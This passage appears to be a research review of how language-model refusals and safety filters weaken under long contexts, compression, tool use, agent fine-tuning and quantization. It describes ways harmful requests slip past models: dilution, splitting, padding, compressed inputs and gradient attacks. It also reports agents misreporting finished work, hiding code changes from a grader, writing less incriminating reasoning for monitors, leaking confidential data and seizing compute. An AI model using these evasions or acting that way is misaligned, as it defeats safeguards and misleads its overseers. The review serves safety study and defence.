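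The last column is relevant because developers often do preference training only on short examples. For models that read a million tokens, the *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (2025) describes using examples of at most 8,192 tokens. The earlier *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives two reasons for using short examples in reinforcement learning: long inputs take a lot of compute, and few reward models can judge them. In both reports, general preference scores still improved on long tasks. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, safety carried over only partly, as training on the long examples added 4 to 5 points more than training on the short versions. However, LongSafetyBench is a multiple-choice test, so it measures whether a model picks the safe reply, not whether it would write one.

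### Compressing the input

Instead of extending the window, a developer can shorten the text. In context compression, an encoder turns a passage into a smaller set of vectors, which the chat model reads in place of the words. In *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, Nguyen and Lin (2026) gave four chat models the same short harmful requests as plain text and in compressed form, using two kinds of encoder (ICAE and ARC). The table gives refusal rates on 156 of their own prompts and on HarmBench.

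| Chat model | Encoder | Own prompts, text | Own prompts, compressed | HarmBench, text | HarmBench, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | ARC | 96.2% | 36.5% | 84.0% | 47.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | ICAE | 97.4% | 85.9% | 99.0% | 77.0% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | ICAE | 62.8% | 10.9% | 57.5% | 16.5% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | ARC | 20.5% | 9.0% | 28.5% | 23.5% |

Training teaches the encoders to preserve meaning but doesn't reward them for triggering refusals. In the two models with ICAE, compression moved activations on harmful requests away from the refusal direction, to about where they lie for requests the models answer. Image tokens had a similar effect in early vision-language models. The test is deliberately severe, because real systems usually compress only the document and leave the user's request as text. It also counted refusals rather than harmful help, so the models may have given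 useless answers to some of the requests they stopped refusing.

### More text in the window

Adding a document to the prompt usually makes the same model's answers less safe. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark unrelated to the training set of the same name, paired 1,543 risky instructions with web documents on the same subject, averaging 5,424 words. All 16 models tested gave less safe answers with the documents than without them.

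The size of the drop needs correcting because the two scores follow different rules. With a document, each model answered twice, once with the instruction before the text and once with it after, and a case counted as safe only if both answers were safe. Without a document, one safe answer was enough. The last column below squares the score without a document to show what the stricter rule alone would produce if documents had no effect and the two answers were independent.

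| Model | Safe, no document | Safe, with document | Expected from the stricter rule alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 77.7% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% | 54.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55.6% | 25.9% | 30.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.6% | 19.1% | 58.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2% | 13.4% | 55.1% |

The rule could explain most of the drop for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama-3.1-70B, but less than a third of the drop for the two smallest models.

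Lu and colleagues tested the effect of length itself by taking 200 cases with documents of more than 8,000 words and cutting the documents to different lengths, keeping the most relevant paragraphs. The Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe as the documents got longer. The safety of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini dropped sharply with the first 500 words, then barely changed as more text was added.

Another test replaced the documents with random words or with documents on other subjects. All four models were least safe with relevant documents, but the kind of text made little difference for the Llama models. Relevance therefore seems to matter more for the GPT-4o models, and length more for Llama. The length test supports this, because the shortest versions already contained the most relevant paragraphs and the longer ones added text that was less relevant.

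Long conversations also fill a model's context window. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that safe replies became less common as a hostile user kept talking, though the accumulated text may not be the only cause.

### Long agent runs

Agents build up long contexts because each tool call adds text. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects refusals using AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks that require several calls to simulated tools. They took the easiest version of its 44 public tasks and padded the context with up to 200,000 tokens, which made it longer without changing the request.

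Adding random tokens after the task raised refusal rates in some models and lowered them in others. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of tasks without this padding and nearly 40% with 200,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but to half its starting rate according to the results section. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often at moderate lengths and more often near its limit of 128,000 tokens. GPT-5 kept refusing at a high rate.

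Changes in refusal rates don't translate directly into changes in safety. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks halved, from 80% to 40%, so some of its new refusals may reflect confusion rather than caution. Grok 4 Fast's score on harmless tasks fell to zero at 200,000 tokens, and an agent that can't complete anything does little harm even if it no longer refuses. The same loss of refusals would be dangerous in a more capable agent. In a few cases, the agent refused only after starting the task, when it might already have used its tools. Most of the models ran through an outside provider, whose filters could have affected the refusal rates.

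GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast completed less of the harmful tasks when the padding came after the task description than before it. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that padding after the task separates the instructions from the point where the agent starts work. Repeating the request after tool calls would remove that separation. But the comparison measured task completion, so it doesn't show that the padding's position changes refusals.

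### Harmful aims scattered through the text

A long document can contain a harmful aim without stating it in any one place. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 100 harmful requests, each presented in four ways. The text either stated the whole request or split it into pieces that the model had to combine. The final question was neutral. The table gives the average share of safe replies with different amounts of unrelated text from books.

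| How the text presents the request | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole (direct retrieval) | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Two complementary pieces (single-hop aggregation) | 60% | 46% | 45% |
| Three pieces that depend on each other (chain reasoning) | 54% | 43% | 41% |
| Four pieces with an unstated link (multi-hop deduction) | 52% | 40% | 40% |

Dividing the request, rather than lengthening the context, caused most of the drop in safe replies. It lowered the safe share from 100% to an average of 55% before any text was added, and adding 64,000 tokens lowered it by another 13 points. A reply counted as unsafe only if it fully achieved the harmful aim, so the safe share includes partial help as well as refusals.

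Individual models differed widely from the averages. On the divided requests, GPT-OSS-120B's safety rate fell from 91% without added text to 40% at 64,000 tokens, while GPT-5.2's fell only from 85% to 78%. Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 44% to 60%. Gemini 3 Flash's rate fell even on requests stated whole, from 100% to 55%.

The models could usually work out what the pieces meant. When Fu and colleagues split harmless requests the same way, GPT-OSS-20B reconstructed 95 to 100% of them at every context length. GPT-OSS-120B responded more safely when it reasoned more. At 64,000 tokens, its share of safe responses rose from 12% with low reasoning effort to 40% with medium and 63% with high. This fits its training to reason about safety rules.

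Here the model often seems not to recognise the harm, whereas in many other cases of weakened refusal it recognised the harm and helped anyway. With 16,000 tokens of text and low effort, 72.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's replies combined the pieces without identifying the result as harmful, compared with 13.0% at high effort. However, the low-effort traces averaged only 311 characters, so the model may have recognised the harm without writing it down.

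Safety training made replies safer but increased over-refusal, a common side effect of such repairs. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave safe replies to 34.2% of the divided requests, compared with 55.0% after training with STAR-1 and 82.3% with another method, SafePATH. Over-refusal rose from 1.6% to 36.4% with STAR-1 and 41.2% with SafePATH.

### Dilution or length

Adding harmless text around a harmful passage makes the input longer and the passage a smaller part of it. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) separated these two effects in safety filters, which are models that label text as safe or unsafe. They tested 15 filters, counting the strict and loose settings of two models separately. In one version of the test, they surrounded the harmful passage with neutral Wikipedia text. In the other, they filled the whole input with copies of the passage, so the input grew without the harmful proportion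 shrinking.

| Input | Detected at 256 words | Detected at 32,768 words | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful passage in harmless text | 76.0% | 25.1% | −50.9 |
| Harmful passage repeated | 85.4% | 67.5% | −17.9 |

If the two effects add up, dilution accounts for about 33 of the 51 points. This estimate is rough because repetition also gives the filter many chances to detect the harm. Some of the lost detections were formatting failures. WildGuard's detection rate fell from 86.4% to 0.1%, but about 40% of its outputs at the longest length were unreadable.

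The way attention works helps to explain dilution. A model's attention weights, which set how much each token contributes, always add up to 1. If a harmful passage has *n* tokens, the surrounding text has *m*, and each harmful token gets *w* times the weight of a harmless one, the passage's share is

$$\frac{wn}{wn+m}.$$

With *n* = 100 and *w* = 10, the harmful passage's calculated share of attention falls from 87% with 150 harmless tokens to 3% with 32,000. The measured fall was smaller, probably because some attention heads pick out the harmful passage however long the input is. In six filters, attention to the passage dropped to between a third and a fifth of its original level. When the passage filled the input, attention to it rose.

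An intervention supports this explanation. Giving the filters only the harmful passage raised detection from 47.8% to 70.2%, while giving them the same amount of random harmless text lowered it to 24.0%. Shortening the input therefore helps only if the harmful part remains. Splitting long inputs into chunks and checking each one also restored much of the lost detection, but required more computation.

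These figures come from filters and don't predict how often chat models refuse. A filter has to find harm anywhere in the text, whereas a chat model usually gets its request in a prominent place and then has to decide how to answer. Fu and colleagues' tests with whole requests come close to measuring dilution in chat models. Even when a request was buried in 64,000 tokens, the average share of safe responses fell by only 5 points, far less than detection fell in the filters. Attackers also exploit long inputs deliberately, as research reviewed in *LongGuard* shows.

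### Honesty with long documents

Studies of made-up answers disagree about the effect of length. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) asked models about things that were not in the documents. As the context grew, GLM-4.6's rate of made-up answers rose from 10.2% to 78.6%. At 128,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.3% for answers grounded in the documents but still made up answers to 30.4% of the questions about things that weren't in them.

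*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) found the same trend in a larger group of models, each at its best settings. At 32,000 tokens, 7 of 35 models made up answers to fewer than 10% of such questions. At 128,000 tokens, 5 of 26 did, and at 200,000 none did. A few models improved as the context got longer.

In contrast, *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) found no made-up answers to 5,760 questions about missing facts. The study gave two Claude models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two Qwen models up to 512,000 tokens about a fictional world. With longer contexts, the models abstained more often, even on questions that the text could have settled. When a question contained a false assumption, the best reply was to correct it, but Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of declining to answer these questions rose from 0% at 2,000 tokens to 90% at 128,000. Claude Sonnet 5's rate rose from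 15% to 79% at 512,000.

Widespread abstention can't fully explain the perfect score on missing facts, because at 128,000 tokens Claude Haiku 4.5 still answered 82 to 87% of ordinary recall questions correctly in three of the four text formats. In the fourth, plain text, it answered only 38% correctly. The three studies used different models and documents, which may account for much of their disagreement about made-up answers.

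## Tools and training for agent tasks

An agent is a language model that acts through tools. The application lists each tool's name, purpose and required inputs in the prompt. To use a tool, the model writes a call in a fixed format. The application runs the call and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. Refusing in a chat means withholding an answer, but an agent must also withhold the tool call, because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

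A developer can make an agent by giving a model tools, which changes only its input, or by training it on agent tasks, which changes its weights. Many products use both methods.

### The same requests with and without tools

Rodríguez and colleagues, at KU Leuven in Belgium, gave eight open models the same harmful AgentHarm requests under five conditions:

- **Chat:** the model answers in ordinary text and has no tools.
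- **Agent prompt:** a system prompt encourages tool use, but there are still no tools.
- **Tools visible:** the prompt describes tools that could carry out the request, but tells the model to answer in prose.
- **Tools visible, mixed instructions:** the same, except that the system prompt also tells the model to call tools.
- **Told to act:** the model has the tools and an instruction to carry out the request with them.

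The researchers averaged the results over three wordings of each instruction and turned reasoning off where they could. The table gives refusal rates.

| Model | Chat | Agent prompt | Tools visible | Tools visible, mixed instructions | Told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 74.4% | 53.7% |
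| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 79.1% | 67.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 82.6% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 85.0% | 78.0% |

The agent prompt alone had little effect, and most of the changes were not statistically significant. Visible tools lowered refusal in all eight models, by an average of 16 points, even though the models were told to answer in prose. The average drop was 23 points with mixed instructions and 39 with an instruction to act. Total drops ranged from 15.5 points for Gemma-4-12B to 84.4 for Llama-3.1-8B.

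These two models refused almost equally often in chat, so a chat test would not have revealed the difference. The larger Llama model also kept far more of its refusals than the smaller one when told to act, but the larger Gemma and Qwen models kept fewer than their smaller versions, so size doesn't predict how many refusals a model loses.

Some of the drop could come from a difference in scoring. In the two conditions without tools, a judge model read the reply. In the other three, a program checked whether the model had called one of the functions the task needed. A model that wrote out harmful advice without calling a function would therefore count as refusing, and one that made a first call and then stopped would count as complying. These errors would shift the refusal rate in opposite directions, and the study doesn't measure either. But they can't easily explain the drop between the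 condition with visible tools and the one with an instruction to act, because the same program scored both.

### A higher threshold for refusing

The models' activations still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones when the models had tools. Rodríguez and colleagues found the direction in each model's activations that best separated the two kinds of request in chat, then used it to classify requests with tools. These directions scored 0.76 to 0.91 with tools (0.5 is chance) and 0.81 to 0.95 in chat, so adding tools removed little of the information.

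With tools, the signal had to be stronger before a model refused. The researchers measured how far each request's activations lay along the harm direction just before the reply began, and estimated the probability of refusal at each reading. The threshold was the reading at which a model refuses half the time. In chat, five of the eight models had a threshold below the readings of all the harmful requests in the test, so they refused even the mildest. With tools, the threshold rose in all eight models to within the range of the harmful requests' readings, so the milder requests were below it.

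Suppose, with invented numbers, that a request to harass someone reads 3 and a request to build a bomb reads 8. A model that refuses requests above 1 in chat and above 5 with tools would refuse both in chat but only the bomb request with tools. Similarly, in the real data, the refusal rate for the third of requests with the lowest readings was 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools than in chat. The gap was generally smaller for the requests with the highest readings, although Llama-3.1-8B complied with many of those too.

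This account assumes that a given reading means the same thing in chat and with tools. Tools shift the activations in many directions, and the harm directions for the two settings were only partly alike (cosine similarities of 0.22 to 0.71). Different neurons also contributed to them. In the seven models where the researchers could test this, switching off the neurons most important to the harm signal in one setting weakened that signal more than switching off those most important in the other. So although the threshold summarises the behaviour well, it may not be a single quantity that the model adjusts.

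When a model still refuses a request after being given tools, that refusal is also easier to break. The researchers took requests that a model refused both with tools and in chat, and ran an automated attack (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) that searches for changes to the input that make the model comply. Within 40 steps, the attack broke all of Llama-3.1-70B's tested refusals with tools and none in chat. For Qwen3-32B, it broke 92% with tools and 8% in chat. The Gemma models resisted best, with 20 to 25% broken with tools and none in chat.

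### Calls that come with a refusal

A model can refuse a harmful request in its text and still make the tool call. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters a tool that fetches web pages. Each of 296 harmful requests included the address of a real page on the subject. The models also wrote a refusal in 33.6% of the calls they made for these requests. A test that checks only the text for refusals would miss those calls.

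The opposite mistake is just as easy to make, because a model that doesn't call the tool may still give harmful help from memory. Nawal and colleagues therefore add up both routes:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{call})\,P(\text{harm} \mid \text{call}) + P(\text{no call})\,P(\text{harm} \mid \text{no call}).$$

Mistral-7B responded harmfully to 67.2% of harmful requests, though it would look like the safest model in the study if judged only by how often it called the tool (7.8%). When it didn't call the tool, 64.5% of its replies were harmful. Llama-3.1-8B called the tool for 70.3% of the requests but never gave a harmful reply without it, and its overall harmful rate was 42.2%.

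Fetching a page does no damage by itself, so these calls matter less than the ones in AgentHarm. The study doesn't report harm rates for the same requests without the tool, so it doesn't show how much harm the tool added. The decision to call the tool depended more on the requested action than on the topic. When the researchers replaced the action, such as explaining how to produce a drug, with neutral wording, the call rate shifted by 19 points on average, compared with 8 points when they replaced the topic.

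Training the models to refuse the same requests in plain text reduced harmful tool calls in three cases, and the models still used the tool for harmless requests. Some harmful calls remained in all three cases, and the researchers trained each version only once. Refusal training in plain text can partly carry over to tool calls, but developers can't assume that it will.

### Tools for examining images

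Some tools only help a model examine an image. Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, tested 11 vision-language models with four such tools: a zoom, a text reader, a program that labels objects, and a code interpreter for operations such as rotating the picture. The models could call the tools any number of times, or not at all, before answering. A typical request included a picture of a pickpocket at work and asked how to do the same. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the models failed to refuse, averaged over three benchmarks.

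| Model | Without tools | With tools | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 38.7% | 51.3% | 12.6 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 30.6% | 41.0% | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 28.5% | 36.9% | 8.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6% | 39.8% | 5.2 |
| AdaReasoner | 66.3% | 71.2% | 4.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 25.5% | 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6% | 18.1% | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.1% | 31.4% | 4.3 |
| Qwen3.5 | 40.7% | 43.8% | 3.2 |
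| Kimi-K2.5 | 39.4% | 42.1% | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 16.8% | 2.3 |

Tools raised the failure rate by 5.7 points on average. The increase was small in most models, but all 11 got worse on all three benchmarks. Prompt wording doesn't explain the increase, which in the five commercial models was 3.8 points with a minimal prompt and 4.2 points with the detailed one.

The tools' output didn't seem to matter much either. Takehi and colleagues gave the models only the zoom tool, then replaced it with a fake one that returned the original picture. The failure rate was 34.0% with the real zoom and 34.2% with the fake. The fake zoom gave the models no new information, so the damage must come from calling a tool and reading a result.

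The researchers suggest that tool results dilute the original request, much as harmless text dilutes a harmful passage in a long input. Their evidence is that, among requests a model had refused without tools, failures became more common with each extra tool call. But the models chose how many calls to make. A model that is going to refuse probably wouldn't zoom in first, so the extra calls may result from compliance rather than cause it.

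Repeating the request is a better test because the researchers controlled it. When they inserted the original request and picture again just before the final answer, failures fell by an average of 7.6%. The paper doesn't specify whether this figure is relative or in percentage points. A relative fall would be about 3 points, half of what the tools had added, which fits the paper's description of the remedy as partial. A fall of 7.6 points would more than cancel the average rise. Either way, part of the loss comes from the distance between the request and the answer, and developers can reduce that loss without training by repeating the request.

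Tools also change how a reply begins. Among requests that the models refused both with and without tools, 55.6% of the replies without tools opened with a direct refusal. With tools, only 37.4% did, and 52.3% opened by describing the picture. Whether a chat model refuses depends heavily on the first few words of its reply, so opening with a description may make a harmful answer more likely. But this comparison includes only successful refusals, so it can't show that these openings cause refusals to fail.

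Google's own image agent did worse than the models in the main test. Gemini 3 Flash with Agentic Vision failed to refuse 48.2% of the requests, compared with 33.1% for the ordinary version. The researchers couldn't see or control the tools in the Agentic Vision version, which may also differ from the ordinary one in other ways.

### Why the effects differ in size

The average loss was 39 points in the KU Leuven study and 5.7 in the image study. Differences between the tools probably explain much of this gap. AgentHarm's tools can carry out the harmful task, so calling one is already a violation. An image tool only provides information, and the model must still write a prose answer, as it does in chat. This gives it a second chance to refuse, in the format that most refusal training uses.

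Takehi and colleagues also let the models decide whether to use the tools, while the 39-point figure comes from models told to act. The fairest comparison is with the KU Leuven condition in which the models could see the tools but weren't told to call them. The average loss in that condition was 16 points.

The choice of models may explain some of the remaining difference. The image study included leading commercial models, whose developers may have trained them to refuse harmful requests when acting as agents. The KU Leuven study used open models of 8 to 70 billion parameters, mostly with reasoning off. No study has yet tested the same models with both kinds of tool and scored them in the same way, so it is unknown how much each cause contributes.

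### Training on harmless agent tasks

Many chat models are poor agents until developers train them on records of completed tasks. These records rarely contain a harmful request or a refusal. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained three open models on web navigation and, separately, on tasks solved by writing code. They also trained two commercial models on the code tasks. Each cell gives the rate before and after training.

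| Model | Training | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Web | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4-9B | Web | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Web | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Code | 71.8% → 71.8% | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | Code | 22.6% → 72.6% | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
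| Qwen2.5-7B | Code | 70.2% → 85.5% | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | Code | 41.1% → 70.2% | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Code | 50.8% → 83.9% | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

Every model completed more harmful tasks after training. The last column shows that refusals didn't always fall, although Hahm and colleagues describe the result as a loss of safety in exchange for ability. On the web tests, GLM-4 and Qwen2.5 refused slightly more often after training but completed two to four times as many harmful tasks. Before training, they refused almost nothing but often failed at both harmful and harmless tasks because they couldn't operate a website.

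Dividing the harmful tasks completed by the tasks not refused roughly separates the effect of fewer refusals from that of greater success on the tasks attempted. Before web training, Llama completed about 35% of the harmful tasks it didn't refuse, and afterwards about 67%. Its completion rate across all harmful tasks rose from 23.8% to 61.9%, but would have risen to only about 32% if nothing except its refusals had changed. Lost refusals therefore explain about 8 of the 38 points, assuming the tasks it stopped refusing were no harder than the rest. By the same calculation, lost refusals explain nearly all of GLM-4's 9-point rise on code.

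A user with bad intentions gets more help in both cases, but the remedies differ. If an agent has lost refusals, the developer can try to restore them. If it never had many, its incompetence was the safeguard, and any training that makes it more capable will remove that safeguard.

Llama's unchanged score of 71.8% on harmless code tasks should be read with caution, because another table in the same paper gives 84.3% for what appears to be the same trained model, possibly on a different selection of tasks.

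### Putting the refusal back at the start

Agent training changes how a model begins its replies, as other kinds of fine-tuning do. Before training, all of Llama's refusals on the harmful web tasks began with "I cannot". Afterwards, the most likely first tokens were ones that start carrying out the task.

Hahm and colleagues first tried forcing every reply from the trained Llama model to begin with "I can't". The model then refused all the harmful web tasks, but its success on harmless ones fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. The tradeoff was worse on code, where harmful completions fell only from 63.4% to 48.1% while success on harmless tasks fell from 84.3% to 46.8%.

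Their remedy, Prefix Injection Guard (PING), adds an opening sentence to every reply the agent gives. To find that sentence, a language model proposes five candidates, and the researchers score each one by adding the agent's success rate on harmless tasks to its refusal rate on harmful ones. The best candidates guide the next round, and after 20 rounds the researchers use the sentence with the highest total. Outsiders can't edit commercial models' replies in this way, so for those models the researchers added text to the end of the user's prompt instead.

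PING raised refusal of harmful tasks by an average of 68.3% on the web tests and 44.6% on code, and lowered success on harmless tasks by only 1.8%. The increases are probably in percentage points, because most of the trained agents refused so little that a relative gain of that size would barely change their refusal rates. PING needs no retraining, but it works only while the developer controls the start of the reply, so anyone who runs the weights directly can leave it out.

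### Tool-use training and leaked information

Agent training can also make a model do harm that nobody asked for. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 synthetic records of tool use. In some of these records, the agent did something harmful during an ordinary task. For example, one agent analysing students' quiz answers slowed down an unrelated program to get more computing power for itself. The paper then placed the trained model in a simulated workplace where it could leak confidential information.

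Dixit compared these records with several alternatives, including a version from which Gemini 2.5 Flash had removed every harmful step. The table gives the share of 1,000 runs in which the model leaked information.

| Training data | Leaking rate |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6% |
| ToolACE, a public set of tool-use examples | 7.3% |
| Harmless records written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
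| Harmless records written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Records with harmful steps removed | 24.6% |
| Records with harmful steps included | 24.9% |

Removing the harmful steps made no measurable difference. More than half of the 20-point rise also appeared after training on records that Gemini wrote to be harmless. An agent can therefore become more likely to leak information even when its training records contain no harmful actions.

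Dixit's explanation is that a model instructed to write about a badly behaved agent leaves traces of that behaviour throughout the record, for instance in which tools the agent uses and in what order. This resembles subliminal learning in distillation, but researchers expected subliminal transfer to be weak between unrelated models. Here Gemini wrote the records and Llama learned from them, so a visible pattern that any model could learn seems more likely than a hidden signal that only a related model could pick up. Cutting steps out of a finished record also leaves gaps that a record written as harmless doesn't have, and the experiment can't rule out that these gaps contributed.

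The effect was narrow, as blackmail stayed below 3% in all the trained models and none of them schemed against their developers in the other tests. Scores on general safety benchmarks fell by similar amounts whatever the training data, so those benchmarks would not have identified the models that leaked most. The leaking test used a single prompt, so even 1,000 runs give little evidence of how the model would behave in another office with other secrets. Dixit also trained the model by imitation, as a stand-in for reinforcement learning. Real agent training rewards success and can teach a model to game its reward, and imitating these records doesn't reproduce that effect.

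### Refusal and honest reporting in late 2026

Developers now test refusal in agents directly. In summaries of its system cards, Anthropic (2026) reports two such tests, both run without the extra safeguards in its products. In the first, it gave each model 61 harmful coding requests, such as requests to write malware, and ran each one ten times. In the second, it gave each model control of a computer and 112 harmful tasks, such as collecting people's data without permission. The table shows the refusal rates.

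| Model | Harmful coding requests | Harmful computer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.6% | 58.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 84.3% | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85.2% | 79.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 88.5% | 87.5% |

Haiku improved by 18 and 24 points between versions. Its rate of helping with permitted security work also rose, from 88.7% to 98.9%, so it didn't improve by refusing everything. Current Claude models still carry out or attempt roughly one in five to one in eight of these harmful tasks. In an ordinary question-and-answer test about elections, Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all 300 harmful requests, but the subjects are so different that the gap doesn't measure the effect of tools. A developer could measure that effect by running the same requests with and without tools, as the KU Leuven study did, but Anthropic's summaries include no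 such comparison.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at recognising harmful agent requests and avoiding harmful actions. In its tests in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, 18.8% of Sol's runs ended in an unwanted outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, compared with 3.4% of Astra's. A written policy on when to ask for the user's approval lowered Sol's rate to 8.0% and Astra's to 3.0%.

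Sol misreported its work four times as often as Astra on coding tasks that OpenAI chose because they tend to elicit misleading answers. For example, it claimed actions or checks that it hadn't carried out. When a task needed a search tool that was unavailable, Sol failed to say so ten times as often as Astra did. OpenAI ran both tests without its products' standard instructions for discouraging misleading claims.

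Anthropic reports similar results. Mythos 5.1 falsely claimed to have finished a task less often than earlier Claude models. In about 4,100 simulated sessions, Sonnet 5.5 did better than Sonnet 5 on seven of eight kinds of misleading behaviour, including false claims of finished work. Anthropic also asked Sonnet 5.5 to summarise the work recorded in training sessions where Claude had hidden code changes from an automated grader. Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the hidden changes unprompted 96.2% of the time.

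These comparisons don't isolate the effect of agent training, because successive models differ in many ways. They do show that more capable agents can refuse more and report more honestly when developers train for it. Some of the measured improvement may reflect misbehaviour that has become harder to detect. When OpenAI simulated using Astra for its staff's coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The flags came from a judge that read each model's reasoning, where OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating information.

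## Quantization

Developers usually store each weight of a finished model in 16 bits, so a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes. Quantizing it to 4 bits per weight shrinks it to about 4.5 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Basic quantization involves no training, so any change in refusals must come from the rounding error or from something else that changed at the same time, such as the software that runs the model.

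### Rounding to 4 bits

Quantization software divides the weights into small groups, often of 32, 64 or 128. Four bits can distinguish 16 levels. The simplest method, round-to-nearest, spaces these levels evenly between the smallest weight in the group, *m*, and the largest, *M*, and moves each weight *w* to the closest one:

$$s = \frac{M-m}{15}, \qquad q = \text{round}\left(\frac{w-m}{s}\right), \qquad \hat{w} = m + s\,q$$

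The file stores a whole number *q* from 0 to 15 for each weight, and the scale *s* and minimum *m* once per group. In this group of six weights, the range is 0.75 and the scale is 0.05.

| Original weight | Stored number | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 | 0 |
| −0.12 | 4 | −0.10 | +0.02 |
| 0.01 | 6 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| 0.08 | 8 | 0.10 | +0.02 |
| 0.22 | 10 | 0.20 | −0.02 |
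| 0.45 | 15 | 0.45 | 0 |

No weight can move by more than half a step, or 0.025. But one unusually large weight makes the steps coarser for its whole group. If the largest weight were 1.20 instead of 0.45, the maximum error would double. Smaller groups limit this problem but take more space. With a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit minimum for each group, groups of 64 need 4.5 bits per weight and groups of 32 need 5. Eight bits per weight give 256 levels and make the steps 17 times finer than four bits do.

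### GPTQ, AWQ and the GGUF formats

GPTQ and AWQ, two common methods, use sample text to choose better quantized values. GPTQ rounds a layer's weights a few at a time and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate, so that the layer's output on the sample text changes as little as possible. AWQ finds the inputs with the largest activations and rescales the weights that multiply them, so that those weights lose less precision. Both methods protect the model's behaviour on the sample text, which may contain no harmful requests or refusals.

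GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers. The number after the Q in names such as Q8_0, Q5_K_M and Q4_K_M is the approximate number of bits per weight. The K formats also compress the groups' scales, and the M versions keep some matrices at higher precision, so Q4_K_M averages closer to 5 bits than 4. OpenAI released GPT-OSS in MXFP4, a 4-bit format whose levels are unevenly spaced, with more of them near zero.

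### When quality holds and refusal falls

People who quantize a model often check the copy's quality but not its safety. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, June 2026) tested whether a good quality score justifies skipping the safety test. The study covered 51 combinations of model and format: six models of up to 7 billion parameters, each at six or seven levels of GGUF precision, and 11 copies quantized with AWQ or GPTQ. One of its quality measures was BERTScore, which compares the meaning of a reply with that of a reference answer.

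In nine combinations, refusal fell by at least 10 points while quality improved or stayed within 2 points of the baseline. In a tenth combination, Mistral-7B at Q2_K, quality fell by slightly more than 2 points.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
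| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
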